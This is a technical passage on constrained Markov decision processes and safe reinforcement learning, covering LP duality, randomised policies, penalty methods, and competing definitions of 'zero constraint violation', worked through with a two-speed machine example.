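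$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')}.$$

If a state has a total share of zero, the policy can take any action there. This policy produces the shares in the solution because the balance equations make the state totals a stationary distribution of the policy's Markov chain, and a unichain process has only one such distribution for each policy.

Policies with memory cannot do better than stationary ones. The number of times the process enters a state and the number of times it leaves differ by at most one, so the long-run shares of any policy satisfy the balance equations. Some stationary policy then has the same shares, and therefore the same reward and cost.

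For the two-speed machine with a fast share of $f$, the balance equation for the hot state gives the same hot share as before, $0.1+0.4f$. The limit therefore caps $f$ at 0.25 and the reward at 0.625. One solution is:

| | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Hot | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Dividing each row by its total gives a probability of 0.25 for fast in both states, which is the even policy from the previous section.

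The programme has one unknown for each state-action pair and roughly one equation for each state. Finding the transition probabilities in those equations is usually harder than solving the programme.

### How much randomness the best policy needs

The machine has only four deterministic stationary policies:

| Policy | Hot share | Reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.100 | 0.500 | yes |
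| Fast only when hot | 0.167 | 0.583 | yes |
| Fast only when cool | 0.357 | 0.821 | no |
| Always fast | 0.500 | 1.000 | no |

The best one within the limit leaves some of the permitted heat unused. Randomising uses the rest and earns 0.625, about 7% more.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, a 1989 paper by Keith Ross, proves that with $K$ average-cost limits, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most $K$ states. This follows from counting the positive shares. With $S$ states, the programme has $S$ independent equations, because one of the balance equations follows from the others. Together with the $K$ cost limits, these equations allow at most $S+K$ positive shares at any corner of the feasible region, and some corner is always optimal. If the policy at that corner visits every state, each state has at least one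 positive share, which leaves at most $K$ for additional actions.

The even policy randomises in both states, so it isn't a corner. The share of hot-fast steps can take any value from 0 to 0.2 without changing the reward or the cost, provided the other shares adjust. A share of 0.2 gives the clustered policy from the previous section, which always runs fast when hot. A share of 0 gives a policy that never runs fast when hot and runs fast with probability 0.3125 when cool. Both policies are corners and randomise only in the cool state, but 1 in 16 hot spells lasts five steps or more under the clustered policy, compared with 1 in 10,000 under the other.

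A solver that stops at a corner may return either policy. The designer can control which one by solving a second programme that minimises the share of hot-fast steps while keeping the reward at 0.625. This makes long hot spells much rarer.

The bound on randomness also holds for larger state and action spaces. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends it to countably infinite state spaces. González Hernández and Villarreal (2009), in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, allow general state and action spaces and find an optimal policy that combines at most $m+1$ deterministic policies for $m$ constraints. In the machine example, one such combination gives the always-fast policy a weight of 0.25 and the always-slow policy a weight of 0.75. If the operator drew one of these policies for each machine at installation and kept it forever,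 a quarter of all machines would be hot half the time, which is over the limit. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures with the same weights instead gives a stationary policy that meets the limit on every machine.

An operator who objects to random choices can use a schedule. For a single constraint, Ross's paper also shows that a round-robin policy, which changes over time but doesn't randomise, is optimal. On the machine, it is enough to run fast on every fourth step, which earns 0.625 with a hot share of 0.2. An auditor can check the log against the schedule. The policy needs some memory, here a counter from one to four.

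Ruling out both randomness and memory makes the problem much harder to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that even checking whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a route through a network that visits each of $N$ points exactly once and returns to the start. The points become states, the links become actions, and the agent must spend exactly $1/N$ of its time at the starting point. A deterministic policy repeats a fixed loop, so it meets this requirement only if the loop passes through all $N$ points. The essay uses discounted rewards, but the argument is the same for averages. It also cites a 1994 result by Filar and Krass that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for average rewards in unichain processes.

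### Putting a price on the cost

The limit can also be replaced by a price. The Lagrangian charges the agent $\lambda\ge 0$ for each unit of average cost above the limit and credits it for each unit below:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is an unconstrained decision problem with reward $r-\lambda c$ at each step. The dual function $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ is the largest value of $L$ over all policies for that $\lambda$.

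Every value of the dual function is an upper bound on the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy has $J_c(\pi)\le d$ and so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The dual problem is to find the multiplier $\lambda^*$ that gives the lowest bound. Strong duality means that this bound equals the best feasible reward.

On the machine, the Lagrangian is

$$L = 0.5+0.5f-\lambda(0.1+0.4f-0.2)=0.5+0.1\lambda+f(0.5-0.4\lambda).$$

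The sign of the last bracket decides the best response:

| Price $\lambda$ | Best policy at this price | Hot share | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| 1 | always fast | 0.5 | 0.700 |
| 1.25 | every policy ties | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | always slow | 0.1 | 0.650 |
| 2 | always slow | 0.1 | 0.700 |

The minimum dual value is 0.625, attained at $\lambda^*=1.25$, and it equals the optimal value of the linear programme. $\lambda^*$ is also the shadow price from the previous section.

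In the unichain case, strong duality follows from the theory of linear programming, in which every solvable programme has a dual with the same optimal value. Give the normalisation a variable $g$, each balance equation a variable $h(s)$ and the cost limit the price $\lambda$. The dual programme is

$$\min_{g,\,h,\,\lambda\ge0}\; g+\lambda d\quad\text{subject to}\quad g+h(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a .$$

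The constraints are the average-reward Bellman equation for the reward $r-\lambda c$, with inequalities in place of the equality. For a fixed $\lambda$, the smallest feasible $g$ is the best gain under this reward, so the smallest value of $g+\lambda d$ is $D(\lambda)$. Minimising over $\lambda$ then gives the dual problem.

A solution of the dual programme also proves that no policy can do better. For the machine, take $\lambda=1.25$, $g=0.375$, $h(\text{cool})=0$ and $h(\text{hot})=-1.25$. In the cool state, the right-hand side is $1+0.5\times(-1.25)=0.375$ for a fast step and $0.5+0.1\times(-1.25)=0.375$ for a slow one. The inequalities for the hot state also hold with equality. Since $g+\lambda d=0.375+0.25=0.625$, no policy within the limit can earn more than 0.625.

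*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) extends strong duality to some processes that are not unichain, where the achievable occupancy measures may not form a convex set.

### Why no fixed penalty is enough

Finding $\lambda^*$, subtracting $\lambda^*c$ from the reward and running a standard learning algorithm can fail to produce a policy that meets the limit, although strong duality seems to suggest that it would work. In the machine example, $\lambda^*$ is 1.25. At that penalty every policy is equally good, so the penalized reward does not favor one that meets the limit. Changing the penalty slightly does not help. At 1.2, the best policy is to always run fast, which leaves the machine hot half the time. At 1.3, it is to always run slow, which gives up a fifth of the achievable reward.

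The same thing happens whenever the best constrained policy has to randomise. A problem without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy. At $\lambda^*$, the best constrained policy is also optimal for the penalised reward, so it must tie with a deterministic policy that is not optimal for the constrained problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, by Csaba Szepesvári, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy wins equally often, but only the even mix remains safe if the opponent adjusts.

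Choosing among the tied policies requires the cost limit. If $\lambda^*$ is positive, the optimal policies are those that maximise the Lagrangian and have an average cost of exactly $d$. In the machine example, this gives a fast share of 0.25.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two constraints. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region, $R_0$. From $R_0$ it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. An optimal policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each region.

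We can replace the two requirements with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on time spent in $R_1$ and $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to $R_0$ at every other step. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, all policies do equally well. The dual value at these weights is 1/3, the same as the best share of time in $R_0$, so duality again gives the right value without identifying the policy.

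Fixed penalties work in some problems. Suppose the machine had a medium speed that earned 0.8 and made the next step hot with probability 0.2. Always running at medium speed would make the machine hot exactly as often as the limit allows, and any penalty between about 0.67 and 3 would make this the unique best policy. In general, a penalty can make a deterministic policy on the boundary between achievable rewards and costs uniquely optimal, but never a mixture of two. Large problems often have many such policies with similar costs, so a well-tuned penalty can come close to the limit. The tuning still depends on transition probabilities that a learner doesn't know.

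One solution, from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, is to keep updating the multiplier while the agent operates, so that the agent alternates between policies and meets the requirements on average.

### Can a single reward express the goal?

Szepesvári treats the failure of fixed penalties as evidence against the reward hypothesis, the proposal that maximising one reward signal can express every goal. The essay's formal claim is only that a constrained problem cannot in general be converted into an ordinary decision problem with the same states and actions. A larger state space can get around this. If the machine's state included a counter, a designer could reward it for running fast on every fourth step. But to write that reward, the designer would first have to solve the constrained problem.

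Bowling and colleagues responded to the essay in 2023 by asking which principle of rational preference a constrained goal violates. They prove that, under their definitions, a person's preferences fit a single reward exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns delay. Constrained goals can violate two of the classical axioms, independence and continuity.

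Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. Suppose the owner of the machine prefers the even policy to always running fast, because always fast breaks the limit. Now suppose a lottery at installation makes the machine always run slow with probability 0.75 and otherwise follow the policy the owner chose. Choosing the even policy then gives an expected cost of 0.125 and an expected reward of 0.531. Choosing always fast gives an expected cost of 0.2 and an expected reward of 0.625. Both choices now meet the limit, so the owner prefers always fast for its higher reward, which violates independence.

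The owner prefers the even policy to always slow, and always slow to always fast. Continuity then requires some lottery between the even policy and always fast to be exactly as good as always slow. No such lottery exists. Any chance of always fast pushes the expected cost above 0.2, which makes the lottery worse than always slow. If that chance is zero, the lottery is just the even policy, which is better than always slow.

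The reversal counts against this way of stating the goal. An owner who cares about each machine should not accept a lottery that leaves one in four hot half the time, but a limit on expected cost permits it. However, many limits come from regulators or contracts and describe what the owner may do. There is no obvious reason why rules about what is permitted should satisfy axioms written for preferences. If the best policy under such a limit has to randomise, a designer still cannot replace the limit with a fixed reward on the same states and actions.

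### Slater's condition and the size of the price

An algorithm that searches for $\lambda^*$ needs to know how far to look. Slater's condition provides a bound. It requires some policy $\bar\pi$ to beat the limit by a margin $\delta>0$, so that $J_c(\bar\pi)\le d-\delta$. By strong duality, the best feasible reward $J^*_d$ equals $D(\lambda^*)$, which is at least the Lagrangian of $\bar\pi$:

$$J^*_d = D(\lambda^*)\ \ge\ J_r(\bar\pi)-\lambda^*\big(J_c(\bar\pi)-d\big)\ \ge\ J_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\delta .$$

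Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*_d-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\delta}\le\frac1\delta ,$$

where the last step assumes rewards between 0 and 1. On the machine, always running slow has a margin of 0.1, so the optimal price is at most 10. The middle expression is much more informative. It gives $(0.625-0.5)/0.1=1.25$, which is exactly right.

Tightening the machine's limit to 0.11 raises the simple bound to 100, although the optimal Lagrange multiplier is still 1.25. A learner that relies on this bound would have to search a range ten times as wide to find the same multiplier. If the limit is exactly 0.1, no policy stays strictly below it, so Slater's condition fails. Strong duality still holds, but every multiplier of 1.25 or more is optimal. A method that raises the multiplier after every apparent violation could therefore keep raising it indefinitely.

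The margin $\delta$ also bounds the reward lost by tightening the limit. Wei, Liu and Ying (2022), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm …*, show that tightening it by $\varepsilon\le\delta$ lowers the best average reward by at most $\varepsilon/\delta$. This follows from mixing the best occupancy measure with that of $\bar\pi$, giving the latter a weight of $\varepsilon/\delta$. The mixture stays below the original limit by at least $\varepsilon$, so it meets the tightened one, and its average reward is at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ below the best. On the machine, tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.18 lowers the best average reward by 0.025, while the bound allows a loss of up to 0.2.

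When the model is known, a linear programme that minimises the average cost gives the largest possible $\delta$. Learners do not know the model, so their algorithms rely on different assumptions. Some require a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint, some require the value of $\delta$, and some, including Wei, Liu and Ying's, assume only that a positive $\delta$ exists. The last assumption is the easiest to justify in practice, since an engineer may be confident that a safe policy exists without knowing how safe it is.

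### Duality for continuous states and neural networks

The finite linear programme does not cover continuous states. For these, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality when rewards are discounted. The proof assumes that the rewards and costs are bounded, that Slater's condition holds and that the agent can use any randomised policy.

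Their proof studies how the best reward changes with the limit. Given two limits and an optimal policy for each, any weighted average of the two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the original policies' rewards and costs. The best reward at the averaged limit is therefore at least the weighted average of the two best rewards, so the best reward is a concave function of the limit. A standard theorem of convex analysis then rules out a gap. On the machine, with average rewards, this function is $0.375+1.25d$ for limits between 0.1 and 0.5, and stays at 1 for higher limits.

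A neural network or other parameterised policy cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues assume that for any policy, the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in total in each state. With $P^*$ for the best constrained value over all policies and $D^*_\theta$ for the optimal dual value over the network's policies, they prove

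$$P^*\ \ge\ D^*_\theta\ \ge\ P^*-\big(B_0+\lVert\lambda^*_\epsilon\rVert_1 B\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the constraint signals, and $\lambda^*_\epsilon$ is the vector of optimal Lagrange multipliers after a slight tightening of the limits. If the tightening leaves no feasible policy, these multipliers are infinite and the bound is useless, so here too it helps if some policy satisfies the limits by a comfortable margin.

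The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because small errors in the choice of action lead the agent into different states, where it makes further errors. It grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the bound does not carry over directly to long-run averages. In some processes, fast mixing can take the place of discounting. Let $\tau$ be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. If two policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the total difference $\Delta$ between their occupancy measures satisfies $\Delta\le\epsilon+\tau\Delta$, so $\Delta\le\epsilon/(1-\tau)$. On the machine, $\tau=0.4$ and the bound is about $1.67\epsilon$. If $\tau=1$, as for the robot in a long corridor, this argument gives no bound.

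The theorem also concerns the dual value, and possibly no policy in the restricted class can earn that value within the limit. Suppose the machine's controller could represent only the four deterministic policies. The always-fast and always-slow policies would still produce the same dual function, with a minimum of 0.625. But the controller's best feasible policy would earn 0.583, leaving a gap of about 0.042.

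Paternain and colleagues tested the effect of coarse policies in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best route for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap nearly vanished. With a single approximate policy update for each value, the gap shrank more slowly. Forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share action probabilities made the policy coarser and widened the gap. With the coarsest grouping, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

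Many practical networks are also restricted because, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, they usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. On a machine with a continuous speed dial, such a policy could favour speeds around a single value, but it could not choose a slow speed three times in four and a fast one the rest of the time. Whether this loses reward depends on how well the intermediate speeds perform.

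## Deciding what counts as zero violation

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot compute the best policy within the limit, and it may exceed the limit while it searches. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that a learner cannot explore an unknown CMDP without any violation unless it has some prior knowledge of it, because it cannot otherwise tell that an action is unsafe before trying it. Many papers nevertheless prove "zero" or "bounded" violation, some by assuming the necessary knowledge and others by using a definition of violation that excludes some unsafe behaviour.

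| Question about the guarantee | Lenient answer | Strict answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can cheap periods offset expensive ones? | Yes, the total has a sign | No, only excesses count |
| In which runs does it hold? | On average over all runs | In nearly every run |
| Which policies does it cover? | The final one | Every policy used while learning |
| Which cost does it limit? | The average cost of the policies | The cost that the system really incurs |
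| When does it hold? | After enough steps | At all times |

A guarantee can be strict on one of these questions and lenient on all the others.

### Offsetting expensive periods with cheap ones

Suppose the operator of the two-speed machine divides time into long blocks and runs the machine fast in a quarter of them and slow in the rest. The average cost equals the limit of 0.2 and the average reward is the best possible, so signed violation and regret are both zero. But in fast blocks the machine is hot half the time, so the cost exceeds the limit by 0.3 per step. If slow blocks don't offset this excess, violation grows on average by $0.25\times0.3=0.075$ per step, or 75,000 over a million steps.

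For a sequence of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$, the two totals are

$$\text{signed}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big),\qquad \text{excess-only}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_c(\pi_t)-d\big]_+,\qquad [x]_+=\max\{x,0\}.$$

In episodic problems, $T$ counts episodes and $J_c$ is the expected total cost of an episode. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses both totals and calls the offsetting "error cancellations". A bound on the excess-only total also bounds the signed one, but not the other way round. Later papers call the signed total "weak" or "soft" and the excess-only total "strong" or "hard". Some papers also use "hard" for constraints that the learner meets in every episode, whereas a small hard violation in the excess-only sense still permits some unsafe episodes.

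The right way to total violations depends on the kind of harm. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, describe signed violation as the standard measure for budgets and long-run averages. If a limit on transmission power exists to keep the electricity bill down, power saved today offsets power used tomorrow. But if a self-driving car crashes in one episode, driving very carefully in another does not undo the crash.

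Even a signed total restricts how much a learner can gain by breaking the limit. By strong duality, each unit of cost above the limit can add at most $\lambda^*$ to the reward, so regret cannot fall much below $-\lambda^*$ times the violation. Running the machine fast for all 1,000 steps gives a violation of 300 and a regret of −375, which is exactly $-1.25\times300$. Yu and colleagues use this inequality to prove that their average-reward algorithm's violation grows no faster than $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$.

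### Averages over runs and random draws

*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, a 2025 paper, bounds violation in expectation. As in the two-room example, some runs can be far over the limit if others make up for them. A high-probability guarantee rules out this offsetting because it holds for a whole run with probability at least $1-p$, for some small $p$ that the designer chooses. With $p=0.05$ and a thousand machines learning separately, the guarantee could fail on about 50 of them.

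A high-probability guarantee can still average over outcomes if the definition of a policy includes a random draw. The algorithm in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) rotates among several policies, so episodes above the cost limit and episodes below it offset each other. To get a bound without this cancellation, the paper replaces the fixed rotation with a random draw that picks each episode's policy with set probabilities. Every episode then has the same expected cost before the draw, and the excess-only violation drops to $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$.

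The system behaves much as before. If an operator tossed two coins before each block and ran the machine fast when both came up heads, the machine would still be hot half the time in about a quarter of the blocks. The excess of 0.075 per step disappears from the calculation because the coin toss now counts as part of the policy.

### Which policies, which cost and when

A guarantee for the final policy is enough if all the learning takes place in a simulator, but if the learner practises on the real machine, the policies it uses along the way also matter. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm returns one sequence of policies but explores with another, which includes extra random actions. With the best exploration schedule for each sequence, signed violation grows as $\sqrt T$ for the returned policies and as $T^{3/4}$ for the ones that actually run. Ignoring constants, that is 0.001 and 0.03 per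 round after a million rounds. For excess-only violation, the figures are 0.001 and 0.18.

Most theorems bound the average cost of the policies, not the cost the system incurs. By the first measure, the even policy, which runs fast with probability 0.25 at every step, has zero violation. The number of hot steps still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $0.4\sqrt T$, or about 13 in 1,000 steps and 400 in a million. Nearly half of all runs are therefore over the limit at any given time, although the excess per step shrinks towards zero.

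In a continuing task, changing policies creates another gap between the two costs. If a policy with cost bias $h$ runs for $N$ steps from state $s$, its expected total cost is

$$N J_c + h(s) - \mathbb{E}[h(s_{N+1})],$$

which differs from $N J_c$ by at most the span of the bias. A learner that changes its policy every 100 steps can therefore add up to a hundredth of the span to its cost per step. On the machine this is at most 0.017, but in a system with a span of 200 the bound would be useless.

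Some guarantees also hold only when $T$ is large. In *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, the bound on the final policy's violation is an error of order $\log T/\sqrt T$ minus a fixed margin, so it is below zero only when the error is smaller than the margin.

### Learning against a tighter limit

That margin comes from the most common way of reaching zero violation, which is to have the learner aim to keep the cost within $d-\kappa$ instead of $d$. If its cost estimate is off by at most $\kappa$, the true cost is still within $d$.

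With a margin of 0.05, the machine's learner aims for a hot share of 0.15. The best policy at that limit runs fast on one step in eight and earns 0.5625. This is 0.0625 less than the 0.625 it could earn without the margin, and the loss equals the margin multiplied by the shadow price of 1.25. The margin cannot exceed the Slater constant of 0.1.

Over many steps, the margin accumulates and pays for the learner's errors. Suppose that, without a margin, the signed violation could reach $10\sqrt T$. With a margin of 0.05, the bound becomes

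$$10\sqrt T - 0.05\,T .$$

This is 500 at 10,000 steps, zero at 40,000 steps, and negative from then on. "Zero violation for sufficiently large $T$" correctly describes this learner, even though by step 10,000 the machine may have had 500 more hot steps than the constraint allows.

A fixed margin also reduces reward by 0.0625 at every step, so regret grows in proportion to $T$. A designer who knows $T$ in advance can choose a smaller margin, $\kappa=10/\sqrt T$. For a million steps this is 0.01, and the total reward lost is 12,500, again of order $\sqrt T$. If $T$ is unknown, the learner can use a margin of $5/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, because these margins add up to about $10\sqrt T$. Triple-QA, a model-free algorithm for average-reward problems, also uses a tightened limit.

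Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) apply a fixed margin to discounted problems in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*. They start from the linear programme over occupancy measures, tighten each cost limit by $\kappa$, and attach a multiplier to each limit and balance equation. The transition probabilities are unknown, so their algorithm draws single transitions from a simulator and uses each one to adjust the occupancy measure and the multipliers slightly. At the end, it averages the occupancy measures and computes one stationary policy from the average.

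This method needs $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ samples to find a policy with zero violation and a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Bai and colleagues give $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^5)$ as the best earlier result. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is ten thousand samples instead of ten billion. The guarantee covers only the discounted cost of the final policy. An operator with an average-cost limit would need a further margin of up to $(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp}(h)$ to cover the gap between discounted and average cost.

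### Staying within the limit from the first episode

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that the guarantee on constraint violation depends on what the designer knows at the start. They study episodes of $H$ steps with a limit $d$ on the expected total cost of each episode. Both their algorithms are model-based and work with finite sets of states and actions.

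The stricter algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a policy that the designer already knows to be safe, with an expected cost of $d-\delta_0$ for some $\delta_0>0$. Before each episode it takes these steps:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes. For each state, action and time step it also computes an error margin, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits.
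2. It adds a multiple of this error margin to the estimated costs, so that it is very unlikely to underestimate the cost of any policy.
3. If the inflated cost of the known safe policy is not yet below $d-\delta_0/2$, it runs that policy again and collects more data.
4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose inflated cost is within the limit and uses a linear programme to pick the one with the highest optimistic reward.

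An optimistic reward is an estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty, which draws the learner towards actions it has rarely tried. The bonus has to be unusually large here because the best policy may look unsafe under the inflated costs, leaving the learner to choose among more cautious ones. Liu and colleagues add a term proportional to $1/\delta_0$ to the bonus, so that the chosen policy's optimistic reward is always at least as high as the best policy's true reward.

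With probability at least $1-p$, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the limit. For large $T$, the regret is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3}{\delta_0}\sqrt{S^3A\,T}\right),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. If $\delta_0$ is below 1, the algorithm repeats the known safe policy for at most $\tilde O(H^4S^3A/\delta_0^2)$ episodes. Individual episodes can still go over the limit by chance, because the guarantee concerns expected cost.

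OptPess-PrimalDual is for designers who know that some policy can achieve a cost of $d-\delta_0$ but not which one. It tightens the limit in episode $k$ by a margin that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$, and raises or lowers a multiplier after each episode. It finds the best policy for the current multiplier by dynamic programming, which takes much less computation than solving a linear programme. The leading term of its regret is the same. Its signed violation stays below a constant however long learning lasts, although the algorithm breaks the limit in early episodes.

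The constant can be enormous. Suppose the machine runs in episodes of ten steps, the limit is 2 hot steps per episode, and always running slow causes 1 on average. At 95% confidence, the theorem's margin takes about 500 million episodes to fall to half a hot step. The proof allows for the largest possible violation in every one of those episodes. A practitioner would use a far smaller margin, but the theorem would then no longer apply.

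Both algorithms rely on episodes. For long-run averages, Liu and colleagues cite a method by Zheng and Ratliff that has zero violation and regret of order $T^{3/4}$, but it requires known transition probabilities.

The regret of OptPess-LP depends on the safe policy that the designer happens to know, which may be only just safe. An operator might know, for example, that running the machine fast on 22.5% of steps keeps the hot share at 0.19. The margin $\delta_0$ is then 0.01, although always running slow would give a margin of 0.1. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, remove most of this disadvantage. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, begins with the known policy and searches for a safer one while meeting the limit in every episode. Within $\tilde O(1/(\delta_0\delta))$ episodes it finds a policy with at least half the largest possible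 margin $\delta$, and uses that policy as its fallback from then on. Its regret is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt T}{\delta}+\frac{1}{\delta_0\,\delta}\right),$$

and Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For an operator who starts with a margin of 0.01, the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ falls from 100 to 10.

MA-OPS meets the limit in every episode partly by choosing its policy at random. Before each episode it draws either the fallback policy or a more rewarding candidate whose cost is still uncertain, and it follows that policy to the end. If the candidate's hot share could be as high as 0.5 and the fallback's is 0.1, the candidate runs with probability 0.25. This keeps the expected hot share to at most 0.2, but one episode in four may be as hot as the fast blocks in the earlier example. That does not matter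 when episodes are short and harm builds up slowly, but "zero violation in every episode" overstates the method's safety when a single bad episode can cause serious damage.

### What strictness costs in samples

Zero violation also requires more data. Wei, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, work out how much more for long-run averages. Their learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, so it harms nothing while it learns. It has to return a final policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Under relaxed feasibility the policy's cost may be up to $d+\varepsilon$, and under strict feasibility it may be at most $d$. The numbers of samples they need are

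$$\text{relaxed: }\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA\,(B+\mathrm{sp})}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad \text{strict: }\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA\,(B+\mathrm{sp})}{\varepsilon^2\,\delta^2}\right).$$

Here sp bounds the span of the bias for both reward and cost, and $B$ bounds the expected time before the process settles into its recurring states. For the machine, $B$ is zero and sp is about 1.67. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the relaxed problem takes about 2,700 samples and the strict one takes about 270,000, which is $1/\delta^2=100$ times as many.

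The factor comes from tightening the constraint. A margin of $\kappa$ can reduce the reward by up to $\kappa/\delta$, so to lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the learner must keep the margin to about $\varepsilon\delta$. Its estimation error must be smaller than the margin. Since the error after $n$ samples is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the learner needs about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^2$ samples.

Wei, Li and Yang also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can avoid the factor on the hardest problems. In the proof, they construct problems that are almost identical but need clearly different policies to meet the limit, and a learner needs about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^2$ samples to tell them apart.

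The machine is easier than the worst case, because each unit of margin in the cost constraint lowers the reward by 1.25 rather than by $1/\delta=10$. A learner given this rate could use a margin of 0.04 instead of 0.005 for $\varepsilon=0.05$, and by the same reasoning would need only about 1.6 times as many samples as in the relaxed problem.

In a revised version of the paper, Wei, Li and Yang qualify these results. The upper bounds now require a condition on the variance of discounted values. The full lower bound applies to algorithms that sample all state-action pairs equally often. For algorithms that choose their samples adaptively, the proven bound contains sp but not $B$.

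The revised text also specifies that the output is a mixture of deterministic policies, from which the operator draws one at the start and follows it forever. Strict feasibility holds only on average over this draw, so the chosen policy may violate the constraint, just as a machine may when its speed is drawn at installation. In an ergodic process, averaging the policies' occupancy measures again avoids this problem, but the learner can only estimate those measures, so this step needs its own margin.

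Learning without a simulator takes about as many samples. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang study learning in episodes of $H$ steps. Their algorithm needs $\tilde O(SAH^3/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes for the relaxed problem and $\tilde O(SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2))$ for the strict one, where $\delta$ is now the margin on the total cost of an episode. It loosens the limit slightly in the relaxed case and tightens it in the strict case. For the machine in ten-step episodes, where the margin is 1 hot step, the ratio of the strict bound to the relaxed one, $H^2/\delta^2$, is again 100.

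### Counting only the excesses

Tightening the constraint is less effective when episodes below the limit don't offset violations in other episodes. The learner can't use the margin in later episodes to make up for early violations, so the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately.

In 2020, Efroni and colleagues gave an algorithm with $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ excess-only regret and violation, but it solved a large linear programme in every episode. Their Lagrangian algorithms needed less computation but had only signed guarantees, because adjusting a multiplier tends to make the policy swing between violating the constraint and being too cautious. In 2023, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues reached $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ with a computationally intensive Lagrangian method in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their 2024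 paper gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with a proven excess-only bound, of order $T^{0.93}$.

The 2024 algorithm dampens the swings by adding two terms to the Lagrangian, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that depends on the square of the multiplier. Müller and colleagues tested it on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout the run, while the dampened one settled down. Changing the standard algorithm's learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller. The team chose the dampened algorithm's settings by trial and error because the settings in the proof would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

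Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) lowered the bound for efficient methods to $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Their multiplier is zero if an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and $(H+1)/\delta$ otherwise. The higher value is large enough for the penalty to outweigh any reward gained by breaking the limit, but the learner has to know $\delta$ to set it.

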